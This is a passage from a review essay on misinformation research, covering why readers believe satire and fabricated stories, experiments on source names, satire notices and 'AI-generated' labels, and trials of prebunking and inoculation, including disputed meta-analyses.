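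In these studies, the most reliable sign that a story is satire or invented is that it contradicts the facts, which readers can notice only if they know those facts.

### Rival explanations for belief in fabricated stories

A fabricated story has no joke, so the reader only has to judge whether it is true. Researchers have proposed four main reasons why people get this wrong: they don't stop to think, they want the story to be true, they don't know enough, or they have heard it before.

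These explanations predict different patterns of error. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* uses signal detection theory to separate poor discernment, response bias and "myside bias", in which people more readily accept claims that suit their side. Ignorance and inattention should mainly reduce discernment, the ability to tell true stories from false ones. A partisan motive should make people readier to accept welcome stories and less ready to accept unwelcome ones. Repetition should make people readier to accept any story they have met before, true or false.

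#### Inattention

One explanation is that people believe false stories because they judge them quickly and intuitively. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* argues that a large volume of information in a short time encourages fast, automatic judgement, and that people spot falsehoods better when they have a chance to think. Work by Martel and colleagues supports this explanation. According to the review *Belief in False Information* (2026), they found that people who rely on emotion to judge news are more likely to believe fabricated stories.

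But in research that *Medium of mass misinformation* reviews, people who put more effort into their judgements were just as likely as others to find repeated claims truer. Considering a claim's accuracy when they first saw it did help, because they then drew on what they already knew. So this kind of attention is useful mainly to people who have some relevant knowledge.

#### Partisan motive

Plenty of evidence shows that people favour stories that suit their side. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites an experiment in which conservatives rated false claims from conservative sources as more accurate than liberals did, and the reverse was true for liberal sources. It also cites research from Ireland, where people more often falsely remembered a made-up scandal if it made the other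 side look bad.

It is hard to establish motive from this evidence. In the experiment on sources, participants believed their own side's outlets because they rated them as more credible. They may have rated them that way out of loyalty, or because those outlets had usually told them things that seemed true. Someone who already thinks a politician is corrupt will find a new corruption story about that politician more likely than a supporter will, even without wanting it to be true. To isolate motive, researchers would have to compare people who start with the same beliefs but have different reasons to want the story to be true.

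#### Lack of knowledge

Knowledge protects people from false claims less than one would hope. According to *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a claim makes people more receptive to it even when they know better. They proposed that people tend to rely on how easily they can process a familiar statement rather than on what they know. Other studies have found that people do use their knowledge, particularly when something prompts them to think about accuracy.

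People who follow the news don't necessarily know the relevant facts. The three studies of general news consumption in *Belief in False Information* have conflicting results on whether it protects people from being misled.

#### Repetition

Repetition has the clearest experimental support of the four explanations, and it is the only one researchers have tested directly on satirical headlines. In the first experiment in *Medium of mass misinformation*, 110 people rated how interesting 80 headlines were. Two days later they rated the truth of 80 headlines, half of which they had seen before, on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). Repeated headlines averaged 3.22 and new ones 3.04. A second experiment with 206 people found a similar gap of 0.16 points.

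The effect is consistent but small. All the averages stayed below the midpoint of the scale, and participants still found satirical headlines they had already seen less believable than real headlines they hadn't. However, they had seen each repeated headline only once before, and a popular story can appear in a feed many times.

Studies disagree on whether repetition makes satire seem truer to a greater or lesser degree than it does real news. *Satirical Headlines Feel Truer When Repeated Compared to Real Headlines* (Lin, Evelo and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger effect for satire. In the thesis, which came from the same research group, the first experiment found no clear difference and the second found a slightly smaller effect for satire. Given these mixed results, any difference is probably small.

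The second experiment also bears on the rival explanations. Its 155 participants from an online work platform rated real headlines at 3.37 and satirical ones at 2.93. Its 51 undergraduates, who were about 20 years younger on average, rated them at 3.35 and 3.24, a difference that could be due to chance. Repetition influenced both groups to a similar extent, so the students' trouble was in telling satire from news in the first place. A lack of background knowledge is one likely reason, and carelessness is another. The comparison was unplanned, and the student sample was small.

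#### Measuring several explanations together

The newest large study, from Italy, is *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic* (Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues, 2026). It tested how well a representative sample of 3,025 people could tell real news from fake. People did worse if they held right-wing, populist or conspiracist views, or if they scored low on "need for cognition" (enjoyment of effortful thinking) or "need for closure" (the wish for definite answers).

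Worldview and habits of thought both predict who makes these errors, and neither explanation has replaced the other. But the study measured existing traits and didn't change people's motives or attention, so it can't show that either one causes the errors. The result for right-wing views also depends on which false stories the researchers chose. *Belief in False Information* found the same political pattern in every study it analysed, but Garrett and colleagues used matched claims against each American party and found similar levels of belief whichever party a claim attacked.

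The four explanations are compatible, since the same reader can be tired, partisan, ill-informed and have seen the story before. For satire, lack of knowledge seems the most basic, because a reader who doesn't notice that a story contradicts the facts has no reason to think harder about it.

### What each explanation predicts for AI news

None of these experiments used stories about AI, so everything that follows is inference.

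If lack of knowledge is the main problem, people should believe jokes and fabrications about AI and also dismiss true reports. West and Horvitz found that 64% of the satirical headlines they analysed in detail relied on a contrast between something possible and something impossible. That contrast is easy to see in a joke about a psychiatrist diagnosing God, but many readers don't know what is possible with AI. "Chatbot diagnosed with bipolar disorder" could be a joke, or a clumsy headline about a real experiment that gave psychiatric questionnaires to a chatbot. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly, so someone who learned a few years ago what chatbots couldn't do may now confidently reject accurate reports.

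If inattention causes these mistakes, they should occur mainly among people who are skimming, and asking readers to slow down should help. It should help most with stories that anyone can check against common sense, such as one in which the dates don't add up. It should help little with a claim about what a new model achieved in a laboratory test, because a reader who doesn't know what such models can do may think about the claim at length and still be unable to judge it.

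People can want an AI story to be true for reasons other than party loyalty. Someone who fears the technology has a reason to believe an invented accident, and someone who has invested in it has a reason to believe an invented breakthrough. If these motives affect what people believe, average belief could look moderate while the two groups made opposite mistakes. To detect this, a survey would need to ask what people hope for and fear from AI as well as how they vote.

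Repetition would favour the AI stories that circulate most, whether or not they are true. The tale of the drone that killed its operator reached people as news, as a correction and as a joke, and each retelling may have made it feel a little more familiar. True reports of accidents should become more familiar in the same way, but only if they are repeated as often.

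## Experiments with source names and labels

Readers who know too little about a subject to judge a story by its content can still judge it by its source. The source is obvious on The Onion's own website but becomes less obvious each time someone shares the story, and platforms, publishers and fact-checkers have tried to compensate by adding labels. In experiments, most labels slightly reduce belief in false stories, and several kinds also reduce belief in true ones.

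### How a story loses its source

A shared link normally shows the publisher's name in small type near the headline, but a screenshot may crop it out. Copied text includes the name only if the person copying adds it, and a paraphrase contains only the claim. Viewers of Rossiya One heard a paraphrase of Panorama's interview, so even a large disclaimer on Panorama's website could not have warned them. A chatbot's summary of a satirical article can also omit the source.

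Digital records of origin get lost just as easily. Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted C2PA, a standard under which software attaches to an image file a signed record of its author, editing history and any AI tool used. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) explain in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that anyone can remove this record by taking a screenshot, and that platforms that don't support the standard may strip the record out.

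Even a visible source helps only readers who look at it and know what it is. Lead Stories gives the example of a foreign journalist who has never heard of The Onion. In a 2017 experiment covered by Science News Explores' *Warnings may help flag fake news, but they also backfire*, the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand put the publisher's logo under each headline. People became no better at telling true headlines from false ones, but every post already named its source, so the experiment tested the effect of making the source more prominent, not of removing it.

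People also overlook or forget notices that are much harder to miss than a publisher's name. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2025) showed people eight social media posts, four of them false, and attached warnings to the false ones for most participants. Afterwards, about 90% of the people in the warning groups said they had seen warnings, but on average they recalled only 60% of the headlines that had carried one. They had rated how much they trusted each post just minutes earlier, so someone scrolling through a feed would probably remember less.

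### The same satire under two names

In April 2016 the Boston Globe printed a satirical front page imagining the news a year later under President Trump, including riots and soldiers refusing to kill the families of terrorists. That June, 366 people took part in an online experiment based on it. One group read the satire under the Globe's name, another read it under The Onion's name, and a third read ordinary news reports on the same topics under the Globe's name.

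Participants rated how accurate, fair, unbiased, complete and trustworthy the outlet was, from 1 to 7. The Globe averaged 4.28 among people who had read its news reports and 3.18 among those who had read its satire. If the three groups were of similar size, the overall average implies a score of roughly 2.3 for The Onion. Publishing satire therefore reduced trust in the newspaper, but people still trusted it more than the satirical site that had apparently published the same text.

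Readers also thought the satire would influence people more when it came from the Globe. Their combined ratings of its influence on themselves and on the average American were 7.70 out of 14 for the Globe and 6.92 for The Onion. The groups did not clearly differ in how willing they were to share what they had read.

The experiment shows that readers give more weight to a joke when a newspaper's name is on it. The researchers did not ask whether anyone believed the stories literally, and a page about events a year in the future would have been hard to mistake for current news. If a newspaper's name also makes literal belief more likely, a satirical story should do more harm when it reappears under a name that sounds like a news outlet, as the story about the missing plane did on "Branson Area Breaking News".

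### Notices that call a story satire

In two experiments published in 2019, Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen tested whether a label can replace the missing source cue. They showed people inaccurate Facebook-style political posts with one of three notices. The notices said that fact-checkers disputed the post, that other users disputed it, or that its publisher described itself as a source of humour.

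The first experiment questioned 218 people in two waves. The humour notice reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them more than either of the other notices did, especially among people already inclined to believe the claim. People who saw it also resented it less and thought better of the labelling system. The second experiment, with 610 people, produced the same pattern. None of the notices made people believe a post more.

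Garrett and Poulsen suggest that the humour notice works because it explains why a false story would exist, by saying that the publisher calls it a joke. Readers can accept that explanation without conceding that their side has lied. A "disputed" label shows only that somebody disagrees with the story.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for the idea that reasons matter. In the study, Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Some labels gave only a verdict, that the image could mislead people, while others explained how the image was made or did both. The reported averages imply that the verdict alone reduced belief in the post's claim by about 0.21 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). When the label also said that AI had generated the image,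 the reduction was 0.34 SD.

That result fits Garrett and Poulsen's explanation but doesn't prove it, because two warnings may be more persuasive than one. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites further evidence from Li and Lu, who found that people responded more favourably to AI-generated news images when the label gave the outlet's reason for using them as protecting someone's privacy rather than saving money. The reason given in a label can therefore change people's reactions even when the label discloses the same basic fact.

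Readers may instead believe the satire notice because it comes from the publisher. A fact-checker might be biased, but a publisher has little motive to call its own true story a joke. An experiment could test this by having fact-checkers issue the notice in one condition and the publisher issue it in another. If the reason given in the notice matters rather than its source, both versions should work equally well.

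Larger studies have found that warnings from fact-checkers modestly reduce belief. An experiment with 218 people spread over several conditions can easily miss a modest effect, so the two experiments do not establish that such warnings are useless.

### Who gives the warning, and how specific it is

Horne tested whether changing the named source of an otherwise similar warning changes its effect, in a study of 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter. The warnings on false posts came from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool, and a control group saw none. Horne measured trust in each post from −1 (complete distrust) to +1 (complete trust). The right-hand column of the table gives effect sizes in standard deviations for people with a poor opinion of news organisations.

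| Warning from | Change in trust, all participants | Effect size among people who distrust news organisations |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | −0.160 | 0.47 |
| Fact-checkers | −0.127 | 0.21 |
| Other users | −0.117 | 0.20 |
| The platform | −0.108 | No clear effect |

All four warnings reduced trust in false posts. Across all participants, the AI tool's warning worked slightly better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The difference was much larger among people who distrust news organisations, while among people who trust them the AI tool's warning worked no better than the others. The source of a warning therefore seems to matter mainly to readers who distrust the usual sources, which fits the rival explanation of the humour notice.

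The warnings had less effect on sharing, partly because people were reluctant to share anything. The control group's average willingness to share the four false posts was already −3.26 on a combined scale from −4 to +4.

In research described by The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 30% overall, and by more among people who trusted fact-checkers.

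In three experiments with 1,313 people, Horne and Nevo (2025) found that readers who trust labels follow them even when the labels are wrong (*People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*). Horne's comparison of who issues the warnings could not have shown this, because every warning in it was correct.

Wording also makes a difference. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues assigned 2,994 Americans to seven groups in May 2017. A control group saw no headlines. The other six groups judged the accuracy of nine headlines: three true, three false and favourable to Donald Trump, and three false and unfavourable to him. Three of these six groups first read a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. Separately, some groups saw the false headlines tagged "Disputed", and others saw them tagged "Rated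 false", with the names of two fact-checking organisations.

The general warning reduced belief in false headlines slightly, and the specific tags reduced it somewhat more. "Rated false" worked better than "Disputed", although neither tag gave a reason, so a clear verdict has some effect by itself. The tags worked about equally well whether or not a headline matched the reader's politics. Combining them with the general warning made no consistent difference.

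The general warning also made people less likely to believe the true headlines, so at least part of its effect was to make people more suspicious of headlines in general without making them better at telling true from false. A tag avoids this problem because it applies to one story, but somebody has to check that story first, which training people in advance does not require.

A label may still have some effect after it is gone. Kemp, Loaiza and Wahlheim (2022), in *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy*, showed people false headlines, some labelled as false, and later showed them the true versions. People who had seen the labels were less likely to give the false details when asked for the true ones, even though they remembered the false details better. A label might also help someone who sees a labelled joke and later sees a screenshot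 of it without the label. But everyone in the experiment had read the correct story before being tested, and most people who see a satirical post never do.

### When unlabelled stories look true

Fact-checkers can't label everything. If some false stories carry a warning, readers may think a story without one has passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) call this *The Implied Truth Effect*.

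Rand told MIT News that the inference is "perfectly rational", and simple arithmetic bears this out. Let t be the share of stories that are true and q the share of false stories that carry a warning. If nobody puts warnings on true stories, the chance that an unlabelled story is true is

t / [t + (1 − t)(1 − q)]

In Pennycook and Rand's 2017 experiment, half of the 24 headlines were true, and half of the false ones carried a warning. Of the 18 headlines without a warning, 12 (67%) were true, compared with 50% of the whole set, so a reader would have been right to trust them more than if no headlines had carried warnings.

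By the same formula, the effect should be much weaker in everyday life. If 95% of stories are true and fact-checkers check one false story in ten, the chance that an unlabelled story is true rises only from 95% to about 95.5%. Readers who believe that fact-checkers check far more stories than they do will trust unlabelled stories too much. Explaining the labelling policy may not prevent this, since *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the implied truth effect persisted when researchers explained the policy to participants.

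Even a small increase in the sharing of unlabelled false stories could cancel the benefit of the labels. According to SciTechDaily, participants considered sharing 29.8% of false stories when there were no labels, but only 16.1% of those with a warning. If warnings reached one false story in ten, sharing would fall by about 1.4 percentage points averaged over all false stories. That reduction would be cancelled if the lack of a warning raised sharing of the other nine by 1.5 points each.

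It is uncertain whether unlabelled stories gain that much. In the 2017 experiment, which had 5,271 participants, people aged 18 to 25 found unlabelled headlines substantially more accurate than the control group did, according to Science News Explores. But when Clayton and colleagues tested for the effect, their tags made no measurable difference to belief in unlabelled headlines, whether true or false. Their groups had only about 400 people each and judged nine headlines, so the study ruled out a large effect but could have missed a small one.

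Pennycook and colleagues found that putting "Verified" labels on some of the true stories remedied the problem. This works because, if fact-checkers label the same share of true stories as of false ones, an unlabelled story is exactly as likely to be true as it was before labelling. On a real platform this would take a lot of work, because most stories are true and each one would need checking.

Satire labels could have a similar side effect. If a platform labels The Onion and other well-known sites, readers may take unlabelled satire for news. The unlabelled satire would come mostly from small sites, new pages and screenshots, where readers have the fewest other clues.

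### Spoiled jokes and disclaimers used as cover

Satirists object that a label spoils the joke. A reader who sees a satire label above the headline "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" knows in advance that the literal meaning is wrong, which removes the surprise.

The objection has some merit, but regular readers of The Onion know that every story on the site is a joke and keep reading. How much a label spoils the joke probably depends on where it appears. A notice below the headline, or one that appears only when somebody shares the story, would preserve more of the surprise than one above it. Researchers could measure the effect by asking people how funny they find the same headline with the notice above it, below it or missing.

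Publishers of fabricated stories, by contrast, welcome satire labels, which can protect their income. According to Lead Stories, Facebook's fact-checking programme placed stories rated "false" lower in people's feeds and showed a notice to users who tried to share them. Pages that repeatedly published such stories lost reach and eventually the right to earn money from advertising. Most of these penalties did not apply to stories rated "satire". A publisher could therefore try to profit from readers who believed a story and then tell the fact-checkers that it was satire.

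A fabricator who wants to deceive readers needs a disclaimer they will not notice. Lead Stories lists tiny type and inconspicuous colours among the ways publishers hide one. It will change a rating from "false" to "satire" if the publisher makes the disclaimer easy to see or adds a line to the article saying it is untrue. Honest satirists can use this appeals policy to correct their rating, but a fabricator who uses it loses the readers who would have been deceived.

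A platform could apply the same principle by copying a publisher's description of itself onto each of the publisher's posts. This would resemble the notice that worked best in Garrett and Poulsen's research, and publishers would gain little by hiding a disclaimer. It would not help with screenshots or with publishers who never admit to joking.

The large platforms have only partly adopted labels for satire. X announced labels for parody accounts in January 2025. That month Meta, which owns Facebook, announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and with it the main system there for rating posts as satire.

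Rules on AI-generated content are more extensive. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn all require users to disclose realistic synthetic material that could mislead viewers. The platforms usually label content from their own AI tools automatically, but they rely largely on users to disclose the rest honestly.

### "AI-generated" labels

Many readers treat an "AI-generated" label as evidence about whether a text or picture is true, although it only describes how the item was made. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. Participants did not equate "AI-generated" with "false", and the effect was a third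 as large as that of a "false" label. They were sceptical because they assumed an AI had written the whole story without human supervision.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a similarly small effect in Britain. Its 3,861 participants came from a random sample of the population, which makes the estimate more reliable than most in this field. Everyone read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page, and half saw a sentence at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. That sentence reduced the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy but not support for it.

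Labels seem to have even less effect on persuasion. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages shifted their views by almost ten percentage points on average. Labeling the messages as the work of an AI or of a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the label.

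Labels on misleading images can reduce belief in the claims they accompany. Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. In the first, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. But all the images were misleading, so the experiments could not show whether the labels helped people tell misleading images from accurate ones or just made them more suspicious in general.

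Höltervennhoff and colleagues filled this gap by including true claims. Their 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the European Union, judged 24 posts. Twelve posts made true claims and twelve made false ones, and each set had six AI-generated images and six human-made ones. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct "AI-Generated" labels, and a third saw "AI-Generated" labels that were sometimes wrong. The table compares the two labeled groups with the control group.

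| Post | Effect of labelling on correct answers |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | More correct |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Fewer correct |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer correct |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

The gain in the first row was small, with people correctly rejecting a false claim 84.9% of the time when its AI-generated image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. The losses in the next two rows outweighed this gain, and average discernment (d′) was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without them. That difference only just reached statistical significance, but there was no sign of the improvement that labels are meant to bring. Response bias did not change, and all the groups already leaned towards answering "false".

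The second and third rows show the two side effects of labelling in one experiment. People doubted true claims because the picture had a label. They also believed false claims when the lack of a label made the picture seem real, much as the implied truth effect would predict. Altay and Gilardi found no such increase in belief for unlabelled headlines, so the effect may be specific to images. About three-quarters of the participants who saw labels in the image experiment wanted them on real platforms, but participants did not entirely trust the labels. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI-generated images, although there were none.

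The Debrief reports on research in which an AI label made false claims seem more factual. But in the studies that *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews, AI labels usually reduced trust. One group of readers found labelled articles less trustworthy even though they rated them accurate and fair.

Reactions to the label may also change as AI-generated material becomes ordinary. Wang and colleagues found that the label lowered perceived accuracy less among people who had just read a short explanation of generative AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an older experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people trusted Airbnb hosts' profiles less if they thought an AI had written them, but only when they believed the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing. If readers come to assume that AI helped produce nearly everything, the label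 may stop affecting what they believe.

None of these experiments tested satire or news about AI, so applying their results to either is an inference. Readers can't tell from an "AI-generated" label whether a story is a joke, a fabrication or a true report. A human satirist's invented story about a chatbot would carry no label, and if readers took that as a sign of truth, they would find the story more credible. A true report of an AI accident would lose some credibility if its publisher had illustrated it with a labelled AI image.

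## Trials of prebunking

Prebunking means warning or training people before they meet a false story, so nobody has to check and label each story. In dozens of experiments, people who had just been trained were better at picking out manipulative posts when researchers asked them to. Researchers still disagree about whether the training also makes people doubt true stories, and there is little evidence that it changes what people share.

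### How inoculation works

Most prebunking follows inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccination. A vaccine contains a virus too weak to cause illness but strong enough to provoke antibodies. According to *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, an argument too weak to persuade people similarly prompts them to think critically and so to resist stronger versions later.

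Prebunking warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of how, and refutes it. In one trial, participants read a warning that some political actors try to mislead the public about climate change, then read facts and arguments against the misinformation, and then saw the misinformation at full strength. The preparation partly protected them against it.

The warning is meant to produce what psychologists call threat, the realisation that one's view is open to attack. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, people need enough threat to start defending their view, but adding more does not necessarily make them more resistant. Threat distinguishes inoculation from ordinary media literacy lessons.

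The climate trial prepared people for misinformation on one topic, which works only if someone can predict the false claims. In recent years researchers have concentrated on techniques that recur across many topics, such as frightening language, scapegoating and false dilemmas. This approach can cover stories that nobody has written yet, but the presence of a technique is only a hint that a story is false, since some true reports use alarming language and some false ones don't.

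Researchers deliver inoculation as text, games or short videos. In a game such as Bad News, the player plays someone who spreads disinformation and earns points for using manipulative techniques. Playing an active part may help people absorb the lesson, as Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues note in *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025), but only people with some interest in the subject will finish a game. Videos take less effort and can run as advertisements. Google has shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people.

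*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a 19-second video advertisement that ran on Instagram in Britain in February 2025 and warned viewers about emotional manipulation on social media. Its weakened example was a made-up headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", which few people would believe but which works in the same way as more plausible scare stories. Technique-based training refutes such an example by exposing the trick and explaining how to spot it, so the video did not need to prove that yoga is safe.

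Even 19 seconds is long for an Instagram video. The team had tested three versions, and between 5% and 14% of plays reached the halfway point.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Inoculation clearly makes people rate misleading material as less credible. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies), covered 40 studies with 85,373 participants. Inoculation reduced the perceived credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations and people's stated willingness to share it by 0.23. But these figures measure responses only to misleading content, so they would look the same if inoculation had made people suspicious of everything.

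In *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023), Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used signal detection theory to reanalyse trials of two similar games, Bad News and Go Viral!. They found that where the true and fake news items were comparable, players had become no better at telling them apart and had answered "false" more often to both. Stafford reports that Hoes and colleagues collected new data the following year and also found more scepticism without better discernment.

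*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and they were better at recognising false stories as false than true stories as true. Training that adds suspicion therefore increases the error people already make more often, which is doubting true news.

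Proponents of inoculation replied with a much larger body of data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos both helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and that neither made people more inclined to answer "false" regardless of the news item's reliability.

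Another meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the opposite conclusion from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several kinds of treatment at once through their control groups. The table shows results for the five largest treatment groups in its main analysis, which included 19,260 of the participants. The ranges in brackets show statistical uncertainty. A positive number in the last column means people became more inclined to answer "false".

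| Intervention | People treated | Change in discernment (d′) | Change in readiness to answer "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media literacy | 5,015 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Writing letters to elders | 1,458 | 0.05 (−0.09 to 0.20) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) |
| Accuracy prompts | 1,150 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
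| Financial incentives | 1,246 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |

A shift of 0.10 is small but can still do harm. The hypothetical readers from the first section reject 70% of false stories and 20% of true ones. The shift would raise those figures to about 73.5% and 23%. If 5 in every 100 stories they read were false, they would reject about 16 more true stories for each additional false one they rejected.

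The two meta-analyses draw on different evidence, so they contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. In the network meta-analysis, only 729 people in the main analysis had received inoculation, and the full set of 30,530 included just 2,711 who had received it without added feedback. Most of the treated participants had received other interventions, mainly media literacy training. The estimate for inoculation is therefore too imprecise to rule out a modest gain in discernment.

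Simchon and colleagues had far more data on inoculation, but all of it came from their own research group. Stafford considers this the main reason for caution. If the group's test items shared a flaw, such as unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, it would affect all 33 experiments, and adding more such experiments would not remove it. The network analysis began with a search of four databases, so it depended less on any one group's habits.

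The scoring also differed. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* converted every rating into "true" or "false", according to its supplement. Where a scale had a midpoint, it treated midpoint answers as missing and left out the participants who gave them. This excluded about 28% of participants, all of whom had been unsure about something. Someone whom training had moved from "probably false" to "definitely false" counted as unchanged. Simchon and colleagues instead compared whole curves of hits against false alarms, according to Stafford.

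The analysis by Simchon and colleagues is the better evidence on inoculation itself, at least for test items like theirs. It is still unknown whether the gain extends to items chosen by other people. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) presented early work on an independent meta-analysis that will apply signal detection theory to the raw data from many kinds of intervention. In June 2025 they said it was "not (yet) clear" whether such interventions sharpen judgement or just make people more sceptical.

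Individual trials suggest that the effect of prebunking depends on the manipulation technique it covers. Biddlestone and colleagues, who include two leading proponents of inoculation, tested six videos on a total of 3,186 people. After watching a video, participants rated how manipulative social media posts were. All six videos helped people detect the relevant kind of manipulative post, but only two, on polarising content and on the straw man fallacy (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's argument), improved people's ability to distinguish manipulative posts from ordinary ones. The video on "moving the goalposts" (changing what counts as evidence once someone has provided it) seemed to make people distrust relevant posts whether or not they were manipulative.

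*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that people who had received an inoculation focused on accuracy were slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action. Their judgements of true statements, on either side of the debate, did not change meaningfully. This analysis was exploratory, so the benefit needs confirming.

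In the network analysis, financial incentives improved discernment by 0.20 without making participants more suspicious. Paying people does not teach them how to recognise a false story, so some participants must be able to do better than they usually bother to. This supports the view that inattention causes part of the problem. It also means that a training course may seem to teach a skill when it has only persuaded people to try harder for a few minutes.

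### Errors in a widely cited meta-analysis

Another meta-analysis has become hard to rely on. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Many researchers and a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association have cited it as evidence that inoculation works.

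Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) checked the meta-analysis against the original studies and listed the errors they found in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. The pooled result for belief in misinformation used 31 studies, but at least 11 of them, carrying 35.7% of the statistical weight, should not have been included. Eight measured something other than the credibility of misinformation, and three reported only a combined score.

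The result for true information was less reliable, because at least 11 of its 26 studies, with 41.1% of the weight, had measured something else. This problem is more damaging, since a general rise in suspicion would show up in the ratings of true information.

Loughnan and colleagues also found six sets of data from the wrong experimental groups and implausible guesses at the number of participants in three studies. Lu and colleagues had used those guesses to calculate both the size of each effect and its margin of error.

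The journal published a correction on 13 August 2025, about two weeks before the criticism. In the correction, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Correction*) revised their description of the methods and added an appendix. They explained that when a study gave only its total number of participants, they had assumed that the participants were split into two equal groups. They had asked for missing figures from four studies and received no reply.

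The notice lists no change to the main pooled results. It also defends a practice that Loughnan and colleagues object to, which is counting a score that mixes true and false items as a measure of belief in misinformation. Such a score can change because of either kind of item, so it cannot isolate belief in false ones. The meta-analysis's pooled estimates are therefore not safe to use, but the case for inoculation still has support without them, since Simchon and colleagues worked from their own experiments.

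### From the laboratory to the feed

Laboratory trials test prebunking under the conditions where it is most likely to work. Participants watch the whole video, take the test immediately afterward, and usually know what the researchers want them to look for. People scrolling through a feed must notice for themselves that a lesson they once saw applies to the post they are reading.

*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a mock platform where people could scroll, like and share. Partway through the feed, participants watched a video of about 90 seconds. It was either an inoculation against emotional manipulation, which had worked well in earlier experiments, or a control video about bananas, freezer burn or curling. The researchers ran four experiments of this kind, with 3,832 participants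 in total, and preregistered their plans for each.

| People | Posts after the video | Effect on sharing of emotional posts |
|---|---|---|
| 953 | Real tweets | None detected |
| 962 | Real tweets | None detected |
| 951 | Invented posts, using five manipulative techniques or none | None detected |
| 966 | Invented posts, using emotional manipulation or none | Reduced by 0.16 standard deviations |

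The video reduced sharing only when every post in the feed that followed was on the theme of the lesson, whereas feeds on real platforms always include other content. The reduction was close to the 0.21 found in an earlier laboratory study, so the obstacle in mixed feeds was probably the other content rather than scrolling itself. The video had no consistent effect on likes or on how long people looked at each post.

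The two experiments with real tweets are weaker evidence than they seem. They measured whether people shared fewer emotional tweets, but an emotional tweet can be accurate and free of manipulation, so sharing one is not necessarily a mistake. This objection does not apply to the third experiment, for which researchers wrote posts specifically to manipulate. None of the experiments measured belief, and all of them tested people immediately after the video, when the effect should have been strongest.

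On a real platform, even finding out who has seen a prebunking video can be difficult. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) report two preregistered studies on Twitter, now X, in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*. They compiled a list of 967,640 followers of accounts that had posted tweets flagged as misinformation, and bought advertising aimed at these followers. One group was meant to see a 30-second inoculation video about emotional manipulation, and the other a video about how children learn.

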